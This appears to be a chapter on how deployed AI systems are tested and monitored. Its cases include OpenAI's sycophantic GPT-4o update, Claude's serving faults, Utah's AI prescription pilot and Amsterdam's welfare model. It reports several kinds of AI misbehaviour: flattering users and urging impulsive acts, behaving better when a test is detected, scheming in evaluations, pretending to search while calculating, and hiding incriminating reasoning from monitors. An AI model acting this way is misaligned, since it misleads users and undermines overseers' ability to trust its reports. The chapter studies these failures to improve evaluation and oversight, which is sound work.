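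The system caught 97% of the severe cases, and it classed the other four as moderate disease, so those patients still got a referral. About half of its reports of severe disease were correct, a fair result for a condition that affected fewer than 4% of patients. The study left out images the three graders could not agree on, and these were probably among the hardest. Most of the authors worked for Google, its sister company Verily or the hospital group that used the system.

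The system still rejected many images. It judged 20.9% of the sampled images too poor to grade for retinopathy, about the same as in Thailand, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and widen the patient's pupils with drops if none was usable, so some of the rejected images may have been early attempts. Brant and colleagues say they set a strict standard to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could choose its own. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* now lists image quality and patient demographics among the kinds of variety that training data should reflect.

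The risk score's developer could have found the problem earlier using its own data. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on its records of 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, and changed nothing else. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

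That experiment used stored records. In 2019 the researchers were working with the company, without pay, on a version for a future release. The 84% measures how much of the gap a new label could remove from the scores, not how many more sick patients got a nurse. That number would depend on which health systems adopted the new version, where they set their cut-offs and how many places they could afford.

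## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of release tests

An eye-screening system does one job, so its developer can list the patients, cameras and clinics involved. People use a general chatbot for so many different tasks that its developer has to guess which ones to test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update did well on most of the company's release tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

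The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of them wanted advice on serious matters.

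### What changed in training

To build such a model, OpenAI starts with one trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

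The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

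A thumbs-up is an imperfect label for whether an answer helped. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and discover the plan's flaws a year later.

### The tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check before releasing an update like this one.

| Check | What it examined | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
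| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | High enough to reach the shortlist of candidates |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

None of OpenAI's release tests for the update measured sycophancy. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. A test was feasible, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

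The A/B test is the most instructive of the four because real users asked their own questions, which is about as representative as a test can be. But OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model trained that way will probably do well on a test that counts the same ratings, whether or not its answers help anyone. Similarly, the American risk score would have passed a test on next year's medical costs because it was trained to predict them.

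Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers saw the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Either way, the testers had no measurement to set against the favourable A/B results. OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

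No release test measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and OpenAI gave favourable user ratings more weight than the unease of testers who sensed a problem. A sycophancy test would have measured the problem, but OpenAI would still have had to act on a bad score. Rules like Microsoft's for missed release criteria would not have helped, because the update missed no criterion that OpenAI had set.

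The decision to release the update may have looked better in April than it does in hindsight. Testers often dislike things about a new model, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off would release very little. OpenAI's two accounts don't include a record of how often such hunches had been right before, which would help in judging the decision.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. This was quick but could only reduce the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. As a result, some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

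The rollback returned users to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback can only remove faults introduced after the version it restores, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test it could use to decide how far back to go.

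The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases are not confined to the days of the April update, so they can't be used to measure the harm it did. They suggest that this kind of error can do far more serious harm than irritating people with compliments.

### OpenAI's promises and later records

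In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would also treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. It also promised to broaden its offline tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

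The sycophancy tests appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public account of the model's safety testing. On conversations resembling real use, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some improvement on this test was likely. The early A/B tests are better evidence. In random samples of live responses, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The A/B tests already had a suitable sample, and now they also measured sycophancy. But the card gives only the relative fall in live use, so readers can't tell how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

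OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. It called the change subtle and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the announcement and includes a complaint that "Great question!" was appearing where it had not before. The test result and the complaint could both be accurate, because the result depended on which pleasantries OpenAI counted as sycophancy.

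Newer tests focus on particular harms and realistic conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on representative prompts alongside the deliberately difficult ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, gives sycophancy no section of its own, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results.

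The same card describes a decision that resembles the one in April 2025. In one set of tests, simulated users hold long and difficult conversations with the model, and OpenAI counts the replies that break its policies. In conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still launched the model, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and saying it would investigate the discrepancy.

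This was a better reason to launch than the one in 2025, because the online experiments tested for bad responses instead of relying on users' approval. But bad responses of this kind are rare. If the old model gives 5 bad responses per 100,000 replies and the new one gives 10, an experiment with 100,000 replies from each could not reliably distinguish that doubling from chance. OpenAI does not say how large its experiments were.

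### Uses that nobody fixed in advance

To judge whether test data are representative, a developer has to know what they should represent. ChatGPT is meant to handle almost anything people ask, and what they ask keeps changing. OpenAI wrote that users had started to seek deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before and had not been a main focus of its safety work. A test set that matched ChatGPT's use in early 2024 would have contained too few of these conversations to represent its use in April 2025.

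The model also influences what people say to it. People will probably confide more in a chatbot that sounds like a friend than in one that sounds like an encyclopaedia, so releasing a warmer version can change the mix of conversations in a way that no sample collected beforehand would reflect.

A test that scores one reply at a time can catch an absurd compliment, but it may miss the effect of a month of mild agreement on someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Its simulated users are meant to test for this, but they may not react as a distressed person would.

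### What a clean test proves

Even if a developer draws its tests at random from real use, scores every answer correctly and finds no failures, the system may still fail on some untested inputs.

If the model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that it passes one random test is 1 − p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

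(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 such tests, the limit is 0.1%, so a chatbot that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 1,000 of them.

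| Tests, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but a developer who wants to rule out more than one failure a day at this scale needs three million tests without a failure. Whether 1,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on the error cost. That number might be fine if the failures were clumsy jokes, but it would be terrible if they were bad advice to people considering suicide.

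The limit applies only to the kinds of conversation that the tests sampled. Suppose 2% of real conversations are with people in distress, the 3,000 tests include none of these, and the model fails in a tenth of such conversations. It will fail 2,000 times in a million conversations, twice the limit of 1,000, and repeating the same tests won't reveal these failures. If the developer knows nothing about how the model behaves in that 2% of conversations, it can't rule out that the model fails in all of them, and the upper limit rises to about 21,000.

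The tests must also be independent. If a team writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the model may respond to all 30 versions of a prompt in the same way. The evidence is then closer to that of 100 tests, with a limit of 3%. A team that fixes each failure and reruns the same prompts until they all pass has mostly learned that its fixes worked on those prompts.

Finally, the scoring has to detect failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 had no score for sycophancy, so they could have shown no failures however often the model flattered users, and running more of them would not have helped.

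### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A pass-or-fail result discards useful information, because a model that almost gives a dangerous answer gets the same mark as one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures over far more queries than were tested.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a given bad answer. Jones and colleagues call this the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, by calculating the probability directly from the model. Direct calculation can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling.

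They then look at how the riskiest question's chance of producing the bad answer rises with the number of questions. The logarithm of that chance follows a power law in the number of questions. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions have at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of questions by ten halves the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 1 in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 10. A developer who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly not see the bad answer.

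Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest-risk questions in the test set and extend it. They tested this method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release something dangerous. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

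Small risks can also add up across many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

These forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions after release. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to a new model. Someone also has to define the bad answer before its frequency can be forecast. OpenAI could have used the method to estimate how often extreme flattery would occur among millions of users, but only if it had already thought to look for it.

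### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to make its tests more realistic by drawing the questions from real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of past conversations and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for faults. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on live conversations to see how well the earlier results predicted the model's behavior.

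OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of fault. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, got 7 right (54%). The replays' typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

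Some forecasts were much worse. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
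| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The error on emotional reliance is more worrying, because this is one of the tracked faults closest to what went wrong in 2025. The replays predicted that its rate would fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous level. Across all 20 faults, the replays were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, although they were better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

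Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their replay system and the live one, and they consider these differences fixable. Changes in what users asked contributed less. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, so a launch committee would not have had quite the same forecasts.

Rare faults are hard to detect even with samples of this size. For an audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers assumed that they would notice any new kind of fault that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000, so a new fault could still occur in up to about 28 of every million conversations. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

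The sample also leaves out users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which some people may choose for their most sensitive questions. Each replay ends after one reply, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' forecasts.

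Replays might well have exposed the GPT-4o fault, because they would have shown the new model's answers to thousands of ordinary questions without relying on users' approval of them. But sycophancy is not among the 20 tracked faults, so OpenAI's automated search for new kinds of fault would have had to flag it. There is little evidence that the search can do so, because the researchers could test it on only one new fault, the calculator trick, which it would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

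Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private conversations. An independent auditor could therefore get a rough estimate without OpenAI's help, even from older conversations.

### Models that recognise a test

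Real conversations have another advantage over tests, which is that they show how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. A model may behave better when it detects a test. If it does, even a large set of tests that find no problems is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and had it classify each as a test or real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, often based on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

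The researchers also examined the reasoning that the model writes before answering, to see whether it thinks about being tested when no one asks. In 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming, which check whether a model covertly works against its instructions, this reasoning explicitly mentioned that the model's alignment was being evaluated. In real use, the figure was about 0.02%. Automated monitors judged that such reasoning also influenced the model's decisions more in the scheming tests than in real use.

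A model's awareness of being tested can increase during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared early and late versions of a model from one training run. Signs of this awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

Replays are harder to arrange for AI agents, which edit files and send requests over networks. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the agent's tools. With only basic information, this model produced sessions that another model mistook for real ones 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

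OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation before releasing its most capable model in September 2026. The new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI later added a warning to the card that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Researchers use that reasoning to detect misbehaviour and to tell whether a model is aware of being tested, so a fall in either count could mean that the model has improved or that its reasoning reveals less.

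## Faults in Claude's service in 2025 and how monitoring missed them

Release tests examine a model, but the answers people receive also depend on the servers and software that run it. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, began to complain that its answers had got worse. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults in Claude's servers and software rather than in the models. The company's evaluations had not picked up the decline.

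### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Began | Known extent | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
| Nonsensical characters or code in answers | 25 August | Three models, no share published | 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | One model confirmed, two more suspected, no share published | Rollbacks from 4 September |

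The first fault affected Sonnet 4, one of several Claude models. Anthropic was setting up servers for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were less affected. The share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

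A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips caused the second fault. Claude occasionally chose tokens that made no sense in context, so its answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle.

The third fault was harder to diagnose. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

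### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic already did much of what the standard advice recommends. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try new versions by hand, and released each change first to a small "canary" group. Anthropic said the evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program would give full marks to a model that made a mistake and then fixed it, though a user would have noticed the delay.

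Users noticed the faults first, but their reports were difficult to interpret. The earliest ones looked like the usual complaints about any popular product, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Few such reports are therefore true, and a company that fully investigated every one would waste a lot of effort. By late August, three faults were also causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other.

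Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The limits protect people who tell Claude private things, but they kept engineers from reading many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic kept the limits and promised better tools for investigating the feedback that users send.

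### What a team can record, and when it learns of a fault

Production monitoring starts with a log of each request, which can include the time, model version, server, input and answer lengths, any error message, and any user rating. The team also needs a dated list of every change to the system, so that it can check what changed just before a jump in complaints. It can keep these records without reading any conversations. Anthropic's first fault was in principle visible in such records, because it sent short requests to servers meant for long ones.

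The signals arrive at very different speeds. These are typical of a programming assistant.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests, slow answers | Seconds | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Stray characters, broken syntax | Seconds | Plausible mistakes |
| Repeated tests on live servers | Hours | Tasks that the tests leave out |
| Thumbs-down ratings, complaints | Minutes to days | Users who notice nothing or say nothing |
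| Cancelled subscriptions | Weeks | The reason for leaving |
| Whether the code worked in real use | Months, or never | Little, but few users report it |

Failed requests, in the top row, are the easiest fault to monitor because they produce errors that software can count. On 27 November 2026, requests to one of Anthropic's newest models began to fail. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from Anthropic's public log, shows that the company posted its first notice at 10:34 and had deployed a fix by 10:40. Poor answers are harder to detect because the server can't distinguish them from good ones.

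Everybody wants to know the outcome in the bottom row, but a team can rarely wait for it. A function that Claude writes today may pass its tests and then corrupt a customer's accounts months later. Teams therefore watch substitutes, such as scores on fixed tests or the thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI. A team can reduce the risk of being misled by finding out the true outcome for a small sample and checking whether the substitute would have predicted it. For instance, it could ask 200 users a month later whether they kept the code.

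### Setting an alert level

In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant answers 100,000 requests a day, and users give a thumbs-down to 1% of the answers, or 1,000. Even when nothing has changed, that count varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 31 (√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). A common choice is to set the alert three standard deviations above normal, which here is about 1,095 thumbs-downs a day. Chance alone would then trigger it roughly once in two years.

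Suppose a fault like Anthropic's first one spoils 0.8% of 100,000 daily requests, and users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the spoiled answers instead of the usual 1%. The 800 spoiled answers then get 40 thumbs-down instead of 8, raising the daily total from 1,000 to 1,032, which still looks like an ordinary day. If the fault later spreads to 16% of requests, the total reaches 1,640, and the increase is obvious. Anthropic saw much the same pattern, with vague complaints for most of August and a spike on the 29th.

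The team could have caught the fault on its first day by counting thumbs-down separately for each type of server. On the wrong servers, 40 thumbs-down is five times the expected number and far more than chance would produce. But every extra count adds a chance of a false alarm. A team that watches 200 groups with equally strict alerts will get a false alarm about every four days, and engineers get alert fatigue just as nurses do. Real complaints also rise and fall with holidays, news stories and new customers, so a sensible alert level has to be based on several weeks of past records and will be higher than the formula gives.

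An average over requests can also hide how badly a few people fare. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. If 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8% go wrong, there are 400 bad answers. If the errors were scattered at random, about 330 people would get bad answers, mostly one each. If routing were perfectly sticky, 8 people would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. The overall error rate is 0.8% in both cases, but in the second the tool would be useless to those eight people. To see the difference, a team has to count users as well as requests, for example by tracking how many people had trouble with more than half of their answers in a day.

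### Gradual release, sampled review and rollback

In a gradual release, a team gives a change to perhaps 1% of users, compares them with everyone else, and moves to 10% and then 50% if nothing looks wrong. This limits the number of people a bad change can hurt and works well for large faults, but it can miss rare ones. In the invented example, 1% of users send 1,000 requests a day and normally give about 10 thumbs-down. A change that spoiled every answer would raise that to about 50 a day. A change that spoiled 0.8% of answers would add about one thumbs-down every three days, which no one would notice.

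Canary groups also help only with changes that a team thinks of as releases. The change on 29 August was ordinary traffic management, and it did harm by exposing more requests to an existing fault.

Where privacy rules allow, human reviewers can read a random sample of answers. If a fault affects 0.8% of answers, a sample of 300 has about a 91% chance of including at least one of them, but the reviewer will probably take it for one of the model's normal mistakes. Sending identical prompts to each type of server and comparing the results reveals more and avoids the privacy problem. In 2025 Anthropic promised something close to this, with evaluations that run continuously on its live systems and separate working setups from broken ones more reliably. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which would catch the second fault but probably neither of the others.

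A rollback is the quickest remedy once a team knows which change to undo. Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back the software behind Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours of poor answers. Sonnet 4 users didn't get a rollback until 2 September. For the third fault, Anthropic undid the change for one model on 4 September and for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the same cause. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, a sensible precaution because undoing a change often does little harm compared with weeks of bad answers.

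### The faults of spring 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced a month of complaints to three separate changes, this time in Claude Code and related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and delays much shorter on most tasks. The tests were probably right, but the company had misjudged whether users minded worse results more than long waits, and it reversed the change on 7 April. This was a mistake about error costs, which more accurate monitoring would not have prevented.

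The second change was a bug. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once if a user left a session idle for over an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests, and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made it hard to reproduce. A short trial with a canary group could easily have missed it too, since people trying out a new version seldom leave a session idle for that long. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

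The third change, an instruction to Claude to keep its answers short, went live on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and they removed the instruction on 20 April. A test that could detect the drop was evidently available, but the company did not run it before launch.

The 2025 fixes partly worked. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the core serving system was working properly, which it had struggled to do the previous August. But its evaluations and its employees' own use again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, and it again credited users with identifying the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted a senior AI executive at the chip-maker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".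 Anthropic then promised more gradual rollouts, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before reaching everyone, and said that more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It does not appear to have published a third account of this kind by early December 2026, which is mildly encouraging.

### Utah's plan for AI prescriptions

Anthropic improved its monitoring after things had gone wrong, whereas Utah began a one-year pilot in October 2026 with monitoring already designed. In the pilot, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without an appointment to adults who have filled in a questionnaire and scanned their faces. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from approved creams and other treatments for the skin, and does not handle severe acne. These restrictions limit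 the harm an error can cause, even without monitoring.

Physicians' involvement shrinks in three stages. The table follows the company's own description, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
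| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | None stated |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a somewhat different version, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. A fault that begins the day after a monthly review could run for four weeks before anyone looks at another sample.

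To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These are proper release criteria, but it is unclear how much meeting them would prove.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%, or 300 patients in every 10,000, which would be alarming for an acne cream. A clean record across 500 patients would lower the limit to 0.6%. Nobody expects acne creams to be nearly so dangerous, but that confidence comes almost entirely from decades of experience with the drugs rather than from the first 100 patients.

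In the first stage, physicians will also stop any dangerous prescription they notice, so the patients' safety reflects the AI and the physicians together. The number of prescriptions the physicians rejected, and how serious the mistakes were, would be better evidence about the AI alone. The 95% target partly covers this, but a system that matched the physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases could still disagree with them about 10% of the time in the long run. One missed skin cancer would also matter more than five disagreements about the strength of a cream.

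Agreement is also a substitute for the true outcome, which is whether the patient's skin improves. Improvement usually takes weeks, so a patient who joined near the end of a four-week stage would not know the outcome by the time the company applied to move to the next stage. Patients who see no improvement may simply stop paying.

By the third stage, each wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being sampled. If the app issued 2,000 prescriptions in a month and 4 were seriously wrong, the reviewers would have about a 34% chance of seeing at least one of them. The extra rule about side effects should catch many of the rest, provided that patients report their side effects. This trade-off seems reasonable for mild acne, but it would be a poor one for blood thinners.

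### Records without the power to act

On 29 August 2025 Anthropic had the complaints and had made the change that caused them, but its staff did not immediately connect the two. Even a complete log can fail to protect users if nobody acts on it, so monitoring needs an owner who must respond to alerts and may undo a change without first proving that it was at fault. A rule that engineers reverse the latest traffic change whenever complaints jump might have brought the share of misdirected requests back to around 0.8% within hours, even if nobody yet understood the fault. The owner would still need judgement about which changes to reverse, because a large service makes many a day, some of them urgent security repairs.

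Utah has real power at two points, where it can withhold written approval and keep the pilot in its current stage even if the company wants to go on. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for day-to-day monitoring, and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla Health's chief medical adviser. The agreement does give the company a reason to be careful, because the company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

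In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April the state's medical licensing board, which was outside the agreement, strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), described each such agreement as "a controlled test" and said that the department had no stake in any company's finances. The pilot continued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that it was still in its first phase, with physicians checking the AI's work, and that the AI's decisions had generally matched theirs over five months. Those physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state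 has started an independent review.

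## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In November 2023, Amsterdam ended its pilot of Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city had spent about four years on the project. The developers had asked nearly all the questions that review lists recommend and had answered many of them with measurements.

Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and the staff sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement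 as the first of its kind that the newsroom knows of. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies had deployed.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

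### What each error costs an applicant

Caseworkers read every welfare application in Amsterdam and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may delay the applicant's benefits. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave journalists figures showing that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

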